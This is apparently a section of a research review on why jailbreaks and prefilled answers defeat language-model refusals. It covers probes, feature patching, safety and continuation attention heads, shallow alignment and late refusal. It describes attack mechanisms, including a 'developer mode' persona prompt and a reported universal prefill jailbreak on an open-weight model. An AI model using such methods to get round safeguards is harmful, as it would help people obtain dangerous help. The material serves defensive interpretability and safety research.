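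He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, also argue for a general pattern, from a study of seven attack strategies on five models. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from safe ones and found that jailbreaks move the model's states towards the safe side. To connect this with particular components, they project the probe's direction onto the vocabulary, which yields one word typical of refusing and one typical of agreeing. Each attention head or MLP then gets a refusal score:

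refusal score = its push towards the refusing word − its push towards the agreeing word

An attention head that adds 3 to the score of "Sorry" and 1 to the score of "Sure" has a refusal score of 2, the difference between them. If a jailbreak changes these contributions to 1 and 2, the refusal score falls to −1. In experiments by He and colleagues, jailbreaks generally strengthened the components that promote agreement and weakened those that promote refusal. Across attacks and models, the size of this change correlated strongly with how far the jailbreak pushed the probe toward a wrong classification.

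However, the probes may not measure harm alone, since a contrast between harmful and safe prompts can also pick up the refusal signal. A probe could then classify a persona prompt that suppressed only refusal as safe, even if the model still represented the request as harmful. This would reconcile the finding with the roleplay study and explain the strong correlation, because both measurements would partly reflect the same loss of refusal.

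### The case for varied mechanisms

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if all jailbreaks worked the same way, a probe trained to predict whether some attacks succeed should also work on others. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and recorded the state of five open models at the last token of each prompt. They used both linear probes and small neural networks, which can detect nonlinear patterns.

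On attack methods seen in training, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and trained probes on nine at a time, testing each probe on the method left out. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The non-linear probes did not fix this poor transfer. Transfer was consistently better only on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

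Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features, but at least part of their result has a simpler explanation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so a probe could predict success quite well just by identifying the method, without detecting why it works. Such a probe would have no basis for predicting whether a new method would succeed, even if all the methods shared a mechanism.

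The probes pick up something that influences behaviour. When the researchers used the non-linear probes to guide changes to the models' states, they could nearly double the attack success rate or reduce it about as much as a simple round of safety fine-tuning. But this test used 100 plainly worded harmful requests, so it does not show that each attack depends on its own features. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features their probes cannot detect.

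Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, go further and look for a separate explanation of each successful prompt. Their method, LOCA, compares a jailbreak with the plain request that the model refuses. It asks which few changes to the model's states during the jailbreak would bring the refusal back. Each change copies the value of one sparse-autoencoder feature, at one token, from the plain run into the jailbreak run. To choose among the many possible changes, LOCA estimates

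effect ≈ slope × difference

The difference is how far apart the two runs are on that feature, and the slope is how quickly the gap between their first-word probabilities changes as the feature changes. If the slope is −0.5 and the difference is 4, the change should reduce the gap by about 2. LOCA makes the best change, recalculates everything and repeats.

For Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average to restore refusal. Two earlier methods, which pick all their features at once and average over tokens, usually failed to restore it after 20 changes. The larger Gemma 3 27B needed about nine changes, and the method worked reliably only from layer 36 onwards.

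In one case, a prompt told Llama to act in a privileged "developer mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at the token that introduces the assistant's answer, and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt had suppressed the harm-related feature and made the request resemble ordinary programming. The explanation from an earlier layer was less clear. It involved five changes, and the last one made the model refuse even though it strengthened a feature for harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread that feature.

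An answer counts as a refusal here if its first word matches that of the original refusal. This test is weak because a model can open with a refusing word and then comply, and Kumar and Ahuja report cases where it fails. In their main results, they also count how many changes each prompt needs, not how much the lists of changes overlap between attacks. If most lists contained the same features, the local explanations would support a shared mechanism after all.

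The location of LOCA's changes may help settle the dispute. In Llama's early layers, it mostly changed tokens of the user's request, but by the middle layers the changes had shifted to punctuation and the formatting tokens before the answer. This suggests that differently worded attacks can start in different ways and then converge on a common place where refusal forms. If so, jailbreak vectors would transfer because they act on what the attacks share, and Kirch's probes might fail to transfer because they detect the differences.

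### What carries over between models

Evidence on which jailbreaks transfer from one model to another is consistent with this mixed picture. Angell et al. (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, found that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers do. They argue that natural-language attacks exploit ways of representing text that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. When they trained one model on another's harmless answers, the two represented text more similarly and more jailbreaks transferred.

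In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied the nonsensical strings that automated searches append to a request, looking for statistical properties that correlate with transfer to new prompts and models. One is how strongly the string pushes the model's state away from the refusal direction. In the published version, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) report that the size of the shift in directions perpendicular to refusal also matters, so the loss of a single refusal signal doesn't fully explain even this family of attacks. Similarity of meaning between prompts was only weakly related to transfer.

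### Safety features that a prompt holds down

Most of these methods examine active features, but about 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any one prompt. Swain and Dutta point out that a feature can be inactive either because the input doesn't drive it or because other active features hold it below its threshold even though the input drives it. Attribution graphs, such as those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, show neither kind of inactive feature.

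To find safety features that a prompt holds down, Swain and Dutta rank features by

CAP = drive × suppression × criticality

CAP stands for counterfactual activation potential. Drive measures how strongly the input pushes the feature to activate, and suppression is the total inhibition it receives from active features. Criticality is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers set the feature to zero. The researchers express drive and suppression relative to the average feature, which creates a flaw in the formula. A feature with drive and suppression both at +2 and a criticality of 0.5 scores 2, but so does a feature with the same criticality and both values at −2, even though it is neither driven nor suppressed much. The individual measurements are therefore more informative than the CAP ranking.

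Fifty candidate features were selected in each of five small or medium-sized models. Across the models, 78% to 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when set to zero. The most critical feature, in Gemma 3 4B, was responsible for 82.5% of the refusals tested.

The researchers then used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model answered. In Qwen3 8B, one feature's activity fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while the suppression acting on it more than tripled. In Qwen3 1.7B, the highest-ranked feature fell from 59.6 to 11.9 as its suppression quadrupled. Across the three models tested, activity fell only where suppression rose, with one exception. But the most critical feature, which was in Gemma, became 16% more active under the attack, so a jailbreak does not necessarily weaken a feature that the model depends on for refusal.

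Part of the measured drop could come from how Swain and Dutta chose the prompts. For each feature, they started with the requests that activated it most, so almost any rewording might have lowered its activity somewhat. Rewrites that failed to jailbreak the model would make a useful comparison.

A direct intervention avoids this problem. The researchers left the refused prompt unchanged and multiplied the activity of the features that inhibit a safety feature. When they raised this activity to eight times its normal level, the safety feature lost 42% of its activity and 29% of the refusals turned into compliance. The same increase in random features from the same layers turned 5% of refusals into compliance. Inhibition alone can therefore break a refusal, but eight times the normal level is well beyond what the jailbreaks produced. Among the features listed for the three models, suppression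 rose fourfold at most.

The findings may also help explain why the rewritten requests succeeded while the refusal direction was active. In Qwen3 8B, the features with the highest CAP scores shift the model's state away from the refusal direction, even though removing them ends refusals. A measurement along that direction could therefore miss their loss entirely. Chua and colleagues measured a different model, so this is only a possible explanation.

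Swain and Dutta tried to restore refusal on prompts where the jailbreak had succeeded. In one test they reduced the inhibition acting on a safety feature, and in another they returned the feature to its level under the plain request. Each change restored refusal only in rare cases. They conclude that refusal depends on several features together, so losing one can be enough to break it, but recovering one is seldom enough to restore it. This is compatible with the successful repairs in the roleplay study, which shifted the whole state at the start of the answer and so could change many features at once. It is also compatible with LOCA, which needed to change about six.

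## Why an answer, once begun, tends to continue

Models that refuse nearly every plainly worded harmful request will often continue from a prefill, even though the request is unchanged. The usual explanation is continuation pressure, the tendency to continue existing text in a way that fits it. Pretraining produces this tendency because the next word in a text usually fits the words before it.

Continuation pressure differs from obedience. When a user asks a model to open its reply agreeably, the model can decline, as Claude v1.3 did every time Wei and colleagues tried it. With a prefill, the agreeable words are already in place and the model only has to continue. Deng and colleagues added the same agreeable opening to harmful requests in two different positions and gave them to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models usually refused when the opening was inside the user's message.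 The attack success rate rose substantially when the opening came after the marker that ends the user's message, which made it the start of the model's own answer.

Continuation pressure also differs from a failure to detect harm. In the Haiku case, the hidden word kept most harm features inactive until the model had begun to answer. But a prefill can follow an explicitly harmful request, where the model can readily detect the harm.

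### Refusals that depend on their first words

The same pressure can make an answer safer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. With only "I apologize", the rates fell to about 14% in both models.

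These models had never learned to refuse harmful requests, but they had learned from ordinary text that an apology like this is rarely followed by the refused help. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal. The safety-trained versions do begin very uniformly. On the same requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7%.

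Qi and colleagues call the result shallow alignment, meaning safety behaviour that depends mostly on the first few words of the answer. To test for it, they measured how far safety-trained models differ from their base versions at each position in a harmful answer. They took the answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. Both models read the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and each then gave its probabilities for token k. The difference between the two is the KL divergence:

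D(k) = Σ p(w) · log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token w, q(w) is the probability that the base model gives to it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the only possible tokens are one that refuses and one that complies. If the safety-trained model gives them 90% and 10% at the first position, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the safety-trained model gives them 50% and 50% at a later position, and the base model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02.

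In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence between the safety-trained and base models' next-token predictions was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. After those first tokens, the two models made similar predictions.

### How training leaves the rest of the answer uncovered

The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(the rest, given the first token)

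Suppose the two factors are 0.8 and 0.9 before safety training, which makes the answer 72% likely. Training can reduce this to 0.09% by lowering the first factor to 0.001 and leaving the second unchanged. A prefill then sets the first factor to 1, which raises the probability to 90%.

Qi and colleagues explain why training would lead to this. People who write example answers for fine-tuning don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse, so the model sees no examples of refusing partway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it wrote itself. Once it has learned to open with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what follows one.

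Researchers supplied Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first words of harmful answers and used GPT-4 as the judge. The attack success rate was 42.1% after five supplied tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the effect therefore came from the first five tokens, and the next 35 added about 15 percentage points.

Retraining a model to stop refusing produces a similar pattern. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of its answers. After six training steps, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

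The divergence measurements are weaker evidence than the prefill results. Later training also changes how a chat model opens harmless replies, so part of the early peak may have nothing to do with safety. Repeating the measurement on harmless requests would help separate these general changes from the effects of safety training.

Safety training can provide a useful safeguard later in the answer even when the divergence there is low. Suppose it raises the chance of turning to a refusal from 0.1% to 1% at every token. This adds only about 0.014 to the divergence at each position, but over 100 tokens it gives the model a 63% chance of refusing somewhere. Llama-2-7B-Chat avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases after 40 supplied tokens, so the shallowness of safety training is a matter of degree.

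The depth also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of harmful answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

### The harm signal under a prefill

Qi and colleagues compared only the models' output probabilities. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the internal states of four small open models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) as they continued from a short agreeable prefill. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused all of the harmful requests without the prefill but only 3% with it.

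Kwon trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's state at the last token of the prompt. A score near 1 means the probe classifies the request as harmful. For harmful requests that the models went on to answer, the average score ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

The prefill could not have changed these scores. It comes after the prompt, and attention heads cannot attend to later tokens, so the state at the last prompt token is identical with or without it. The prefill therefore cannot affect a monitor that reads this state.

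The scores show that the models had strongly recognized the harm in requests they then answered. At least for these requests, a failure to recognize harm does not explain why the models answered. The scores do not show that harm recognition withstood an attack, because the attack did not act on it.

The probe gives lower scores to harmful requests that are phrased differently from its training data. Kwon trained it on AdvBench's blunt requests, which it scored at 0.97 on average, but it scored harmful requests from another collection at only 0.49. Harmless requests that sound dangerous scored 0.21, so the probe was not just reacting to alarming words.

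Harm recognition still influences the outcome when the opening commits the model less strongly to answering. With a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm score predicted which ones it would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Request length and the number of alarming words predicted almost nothing. With only 70 requests, this is moderate evidence, but it fits the idea that a stronger harm signal can overcome a stronger tendency to continue.

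The model also seems to keep recognizing harm as its answer grows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart as they get longer, when one inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and reads the model's state there. The signal is much less clear at the last word of the answer itself. The model therefore has the information available, but the inserted tokens may be what prompts it to combine that information.

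### Restoring refusal in the early part of the answer

If the model has recognized the harm, strengthening the harm signal while it writes might bring the refusal back. Kwon tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 100 harmful requests by adding the harm direction to the layer 12 states over a window of 22 tokens, four from the prefill and 18 generated by the model.

| Change during the prefilled answer | Refusals |
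|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Harm direction over the whole window | 41% |
| Harm direction over the first half | 42% |
| Harm direction over the second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Harm direction at the very start only | 9% |

The first half of the window worked as well as the whole, and the second half had little effect. Once the model has written about seven words of its own, this signal comes too late to redirect the answer.

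However, the "first half" includes the supplied words. In a follow-up on 60 requests, Kwon's edit to the first half brought back 57% of refusals when it covered the supplied words, but at most 3% when it covered only the words the model wrote itself. The effect therefore depends mainly on how the model represents the supplied opening, because attention lets the model use that opening when it produces each later word.

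Part of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model's internal state. In a related test, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same length restored 14% on average and 60% at most. Replacing the model's entire state at the start of the answer restored 97% to 100%, even when the replacement came from harmless requests. Interrupting the answer can apparently be enough to make this model refuse.

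The wording of the opening also affected how many refusals Kwon could restore. The harm-direction edit restored 86% of refusals after a very short agreeable opening, but between 6% and 12% after a longer one that promised detailed instructions. An opening that commits the model more firmly to answering seems to push it more strongly toward continuing.

Agreement alone does not produce harmful content. When Kwon started the model's answer with a cheerful announcement of a poem, the model almost never refused, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions. Under the original prefill, 47% of answers did. The model continued the kind of text that the opening had started.

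### Transplanting the refusal state

A single direction captures only part of the difference between a refusal and a compliant answer. Kwon therefore computed the whole difference:

d = average state while refusing − average state while complying

Both averages cover the early part of the answer, the first for plain requests and the second for requests with the prefill. Kwon computed d from 260 requests and added it while the model answered 100 others. Adding d over the first half of the answer raised refusals from almost none to 74%. Adding it over the whole answer raised them to 78%, while a random change of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. On a second model, Phi-3-mini, adding d over the first half restored 69%.

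This intervention is much more selective than replacing the whole state, and it shows that the early part of the answer can carry a refusal even after a prefill. But d contains everything that distinguishes writing an apology from writing instructions, including the difference in wording, so adding it may push the model to write apology-like text without reversing any decision about the request.

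Another of Kwon's measurements supports this caution by showing that scores on the response side partly reflect whatever word is at the measured position. At the first position of the answer, the state scored 2.80 on the harm direction when the model was about to refuse and 0.22 with the harmful prefill. With a prefilled remark about a fun fact, the score was lower still, at −0.82, although the request was just as harmful. The low score with the harmful prefill therefore may not mean that the harm signal collapsed.

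### Safety heads and continuation heads

Deng and colleagues looked for the attention heads that decide between refusing and continuing. They used path patching, which copies the output of one head between two runs of the model and measures the effect on the next token. In their clean run, the agreeable opening stood inside the user's message and the model refused. In their jailbreak run, it stood at the start of the answer and the model complied. They scored each head by

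effect = D(clean, jailbreak) − D(clean, patched)

where D is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of two runs. If the jailbreak run differs from the clean run by 2.0, and patching one head reduces the difference to 1.5, the head's effect is 0.5. A high score marks a head that helps turn a refusal into an answer.

The paper says the copying goes from the jailbreak run into the clean one, but that does not fit this formula, because a head with no influence would leave the clean run unchanged and receive the highest possible score. The formula makes sense if the copying goes the other way. The researchers also tested the ten highest-scoring heads separately, so the evidence for the heads' roles does not depend on this score alone.

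They set each head's output to zero and watched the attack success rate. If it rose, they called the head a safety head, and if it fell, a continuation head. They then took three of each in Llama-2-7B-Chat and either multiplied their outputs by five or set them to zero:

| Change to three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
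| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Safety heads set to zero | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads set to zero | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads set to zero | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

The figures are attack success rates on three collections of harmful requests. Amplifying the two groups of heads had opposite effects, and removing random heads had almost no effect, so a few heads disproportionately influence this choice.

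The results from amplifying the continuation heads overstate how much these heads contribute in ordinary use. On AdvBench, multiplying the heads by five raised the attack success rate by 48 points, but removing them lowered it by only 4.8 points. Most of the successful attacks still worked without these three heads, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the continuation.

The tests do not fully support the heads' names. A continuation head should also help the model continue harmless text, such as a story or a recipe, but Deng and colleagues sorted the heads only by their effect on attack success. They did check the function of the safety heads, by changing the heads' strength and asking the models whether a request was harmful, a variant of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task.

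In Llama, removing these heads lowered the share of harmful requests that the model identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen, removing them changed nothing, but multiplying them by five lowered the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues infer that Llama's safety heads mainly help the model recognise harm, whereas Qwen's mainly produce refusals and, when too strong, push the model towards "No" even where "Yes" is correct. Heads that oppose continuation can therefore act at different stages.

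### Is refusal suppressed or outweighed?

Deng and colleagues describe a competition between safety and continuation, which could work in more than one way. The supplied words might reduce the refusal signal, or they might leave it unchanged and make a fitting continuation so probable that the signal no longer matters.

The model's output is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the next token must be either a refusing word with a score of 4 or a complying word with a score of 5. The refusing word then has a probability of 27%. That probability falls to 0.7% whether the prefill lowers the refusing word's score to 0 or raises the complying word's score to 9.

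Other features could in principle actively suppress a safety feature. Swain and Dutta showed on ordinary prompts that strengthening such inhibiting features can break a refusal. Shallow alignment suggests a third possibility, that training gave the model little tendency to refuse later in a response, so there is little to suppress or outweigh.

To distinguish between the first two accounts, Kwon stopped the early words of the model's answer from attending directly to the supplied words. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other tokens in the prompt. The decisive comparison was with base models, which have no trained refusal for a prefill to suppress.

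| Model and measure | Prefill only | Attention to supplied words cut | Attention cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version: refusals | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version: harmful content | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version: harmful content | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version: harmful content | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Cutting the link also sharply reduced harmful content in a base model, where it should have made little difference if the prefill worked mainly by suppressing refusal. The harmful answer depends on the supplied words in much the same way with and without safety training, which suggests that the prefill works mainly through ordinary text prediction. A related experiment supports this explanation, because the part of the prefill's influence that passes through the early MLPs favored compliance in both versions, and removing it barely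 boosted refusing words.

The chat version does have something extra. Kwon measured where the probability goes when the cut makes the compliant continuation less likely:

share = rise in the probability of refusing words / fall in the probability of the compliant word

When compliance lost probability, refusing words gained about 24% of it in the chat version and 3% in the base version. Safety training therefore leaves a small pull towards refusal that remains after a prefill. Kwon acknowledges that this measure cannot show whether the pull was suppressed and then returned, or was there all along as a weak alternative.

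Finding the same mechanism in the base model as well does not rule out another that exists only in the chat version. Kwon's cut also can't affect the first word the model writes, because the model chooses that word from its state at the last supplied token. The experiment therefore tests how compliance continues and provides little evidence about how it starts. After the cut, 76% of the answers still contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so most refusals did not return.

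Present evidence suggests that a prefilled answer continues in these models because refusal is outweighed rather than switched off. The results with the weaker prefill also fit this account, since the harm score helped predict which requests the model refused. If the supplied words had simply switched refusal off, the strength of the harm signal should not have mattered.

### How far the small experiments reach

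Most of Kwon's causal tests used models of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues used two models with about 7 billion. The prefill had less effect on the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which still refused 24% of harmful requests. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model refused 15% with the prefill, down from 100% without it. Cutting attention to the supplied words removed the harmful content from Qwen's answers but did not raise its refusal rate. Cutting attention may therefore restore explicit refusals only in some models, even if harmful answers generally depend on the supplied words.

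The outputs were also short. In Kwon's main interventions the model could write only 18 tokens, and Deng and colleagues stopped at 32. A model that complied for one sentence and then refused, as Haiku did after its full stop, could count as fully compliant. These experiments are therefore better at measuring how an answer starts than whether it continues.

Kwon detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a separate check of 50 requests, with answers of up to 200 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 48 answers that contained no refusal phrase. Of these, 45 were substantively harmful, so the phrase test was accurate for the plain prefill. It was less accurate when Kwon added the harm direction, because many of the answers it counted as compliant were harmless evasions. Adding the direction therefore worked somewhat better than the refusal rates suggest.

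### The same weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Prefills also work on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger and more recent model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a test by the research organization FAR.AI on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of requests when the researchers asked directly, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer. The same short text worked in every area they tested, so it amounts to a universal jailbreak.

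The two rates show that testing a model with direct requests can reveal little about how it behaves once an answer has begun. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many as the model in most of Kwon's experiments. Neither its size nor its very high refusal rate on direct requests was enough to protect it. The test measured only the model's answers, so the mechanism inside it could differ from the one in small Qwen models.

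Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed the model, has published its weights for anyone to download. People who run the model on their own machines control the text it continues, including the part that is supposed to be its own answer. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that even unskilled people can reuse one fixed attack text for many requests, and that developers cannot patch copies that have already been downloaded.

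## Why a model turns back to refusal partway through

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave one sentence of instructions and then refused. This was a late refusal, a refusal that comes after the model has begun to comply. It is easy to confuse with several other kinds of answer that also mix help with reluctance.

### Late refusal and its neighbours

Suppose developers have trained a model not to give away the endings of detective novels, and a user asks it who committed the murder in one of them.

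| Pattern | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Immediate refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't give away the ending." |
| Late refusal | "The poison was in the tea, which only the family drank. However, I'm sorry, but I can't say who put it there." |
| Full answer with a warning | "Spoiler ahead: the younger sister poisoned the tea." |
| Refusal followed by compliance | "I can't give away the ending. Since you have probably read it, though, it was the younger sister." |
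| Recovery in a later turn | It names the sister, then declines when the user asks about her motive. |

A model that adds a warning to a full answer still provides all the requested information. So does a model that refuses and then complies, but a test that checks only the opening would count that response as a refusal. If the model returns to refusing in a later turn, the user already has the complete first answer, and the model withholds only what the user asks for next.

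A late refusal can also come before the model has produced any of the requested content. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, give the example of a reply that offers help with creative writing but declines to produce fake reviews. They ran seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts, always taking the most likely next token, and found 8,512 refusals. Only 31 of these (0.36%) began as if complying and declined later, and 29 of the 31 declined before giving any of the requested content. All but one came from Llama 3.1 8B and two small versions of Gemma 4.

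The count probably misses many of the more worrying late refusals, those that come after harmful text. Howard and colleagues searched only answers that a panel of automated judges had already labelled as refusals, and the panel may not have applied that label to an answer containing a harmful paragraph. They also cut every answer off at 128 tokens, so they would have missed a refusal that came after a long first paragraph.

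Even so, late refusals should be rare, because whether a model will refuse is usually settled before it writes anything. In the same study, a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted refusal with an AUC of at least 0.992 on all seven models. A late refusal therefore requires something to change after the answer has begun.

### Recognizing harm in the model's own words

By the time Haiku switched back to refusing, it had detected the specific danger and reached the start of a new sentence, where such a switch fits.

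Chua and colleagues studied jailbreaks that weakened the harm signal, the refusal signal or both while Llama 3.1 8B processed the prompt. When they measured these signals in the model's answers, both were strong again for the persona prompts and the rewritten requests. For the code disguises, the signals recovered only moderately, but enough to distinguish these answers from harmless ones. The model can thus detect harm in text it is writing even when it did not detect it in the request.

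The recognition did not stop these answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal returns too late to redirect an answer the prompt has already committed the model to.

Chua and colleagues' measurements support the return of the signals better than they support this explanation. The sample contains only successful jailbreaks, so it would probably exclude any answer that a returning signal had stopped early, and the study cannot show how often the signal arrives in time. They also measured each kind of attack at the token where its signals peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible. An answer can score well above harmless text on their response-side refusal direction and still fall short of the level at which the model would refuse.

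Kwon's experiments are better evidence that timing matters because they changed the harm signal instead of only measuring it. Strengthening the signal restored many refusals early in a prefilled answer but few later. However, the answers were so short that "later" still means within the first sentence or two. A model that has not refused by then could still refuse at the next full stop.

### A place where a refusal fits

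Kim and colleagues found that models tend to refuse unfinished harmful prompts after the sentence has ended. They also tested whether sentence endings help cause these refusals by measuring the refusal distance, the number of tokens a model writes before it starts to refuse. This distance grew when the prompt discouraged the model from ending its sentence.

The researchers then looked for neurons whose activity rises at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and adjusted the activity of these "termination neurons" in two models with 4 billion parameters. Raising it from a quarter of normal to twice normal produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers. At four times normal, refusals became rarer again and the models wrote unrelated text.

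This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of a sentence ending, since Kim and colleagues did not strengthen any signal for harm. The models seem to have had some tendency to refuse that could take effect sooner once the sentence could end. However, the researchers chose the neurons for their correlation with punctuation, and those neurons may have other effects. The failure at the highest strength also shows that ending a sentence is not enough to produce a refusal, and that something must also push the model toward refusal at that point.

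### Models that reason in writing first

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, or working text, before its final answer. This gives it many more opportunities to detect harm and switch to refusing. It can even begin to plan a harmful answer in its chain of thought, then refuse in its final answer.

A model's written reasoning affects whether it refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models and found that fixing a particular chain of thought made the final decision to refuse or comply much less variable. In the distilled models (those trained to imitate a larger model's output), small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. The same patterns carried over between models distilled from the same larger model. Refusal in these distilled models depends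 heavily on the opening words of the reasoning, much as refusal under shallow alignment depends on the opening words of the answer.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested how far a reasoning model will follow an unsafe start to its reasoning. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had the other four continue from there. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the four models' average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. Reasoning from the safest of the five, a 32-billion-parameter model, helped the weaker ones. It raised the smallest model's share of safe answers from 14% to 51%, but the 14-billion-parameter model's only from 68% to 69%.

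A separate Qwen3 model was safe 95% of the time by itself, but 77% of the time when given an opening from the unsafe model's reasoning and 84% with one from the safer model's. The models followed the direction of the supplied text more than they checked it.

### Training on flawed openings

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little practice at recovering from a bad start, as Qi and colleagues argued for chat models. Peng and colleagues introduced RECAP in 2025 to provide that practice by deliberately giving the model bad openings to continue from during training.

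For half of the safety-related training prompts, RECAP starts the model's reasoning with up to 500 words from another model. This opening leads towards helping if the request is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. The model writes the rest of the reasoning and the answer, and the reward depends only on the final answer. Training adjusts the probabilities of only the words that the model wrote itself.

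The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and training compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose there were only four attempts from one unsafe opening. One recovered and earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6, so training makes the words that led to the recovery more likely. If all the attempts fail, training discards the prompt. RECAP can therefore strengthen a recovery that the model already makes sometimes, but the model cannot learn from prompts on which it never recovers.

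The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. These are the results for a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, beside ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same requests with flawed reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
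| Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Jailbreaks from Fortress | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

The first four rows give safety scores out of 100 and the last gives a helpfulness score. Ordinary training made the model safer but increased over-refusal, and RECAP avoided that increase. The gains on the two jailbreak collections matter most, because nobody supplied any reasoning in those tests. On requests disguised as program code, which were not part of RECAP training, the model was still unsafe in 15% to 21% of cases, depending on the type of disguise.

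The training depends on the openings being flawed. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the model ended up less safe than with no supplied reasoning at all, because it could earn the reward by going along with the opening and had nothing to correct. Supplying flawed openings on every harmful prompt also worked less well than supplying them on half, apparently because the model got no practice at starting safely by itself.

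### Where the first correction comes

Peng and colleagues looked for the first sentence in which a RECAP-trained model questions its own reasoning. They divided the reasoning that the model wrote after a supplied unsafe opening into four equal parts:

| Part of the model's own reasoning | Share of first corrections |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 31.1% |
| Second quarter | 32.1% |
| Third quarter | 24.8% |
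| Last quarter | 12.0% |

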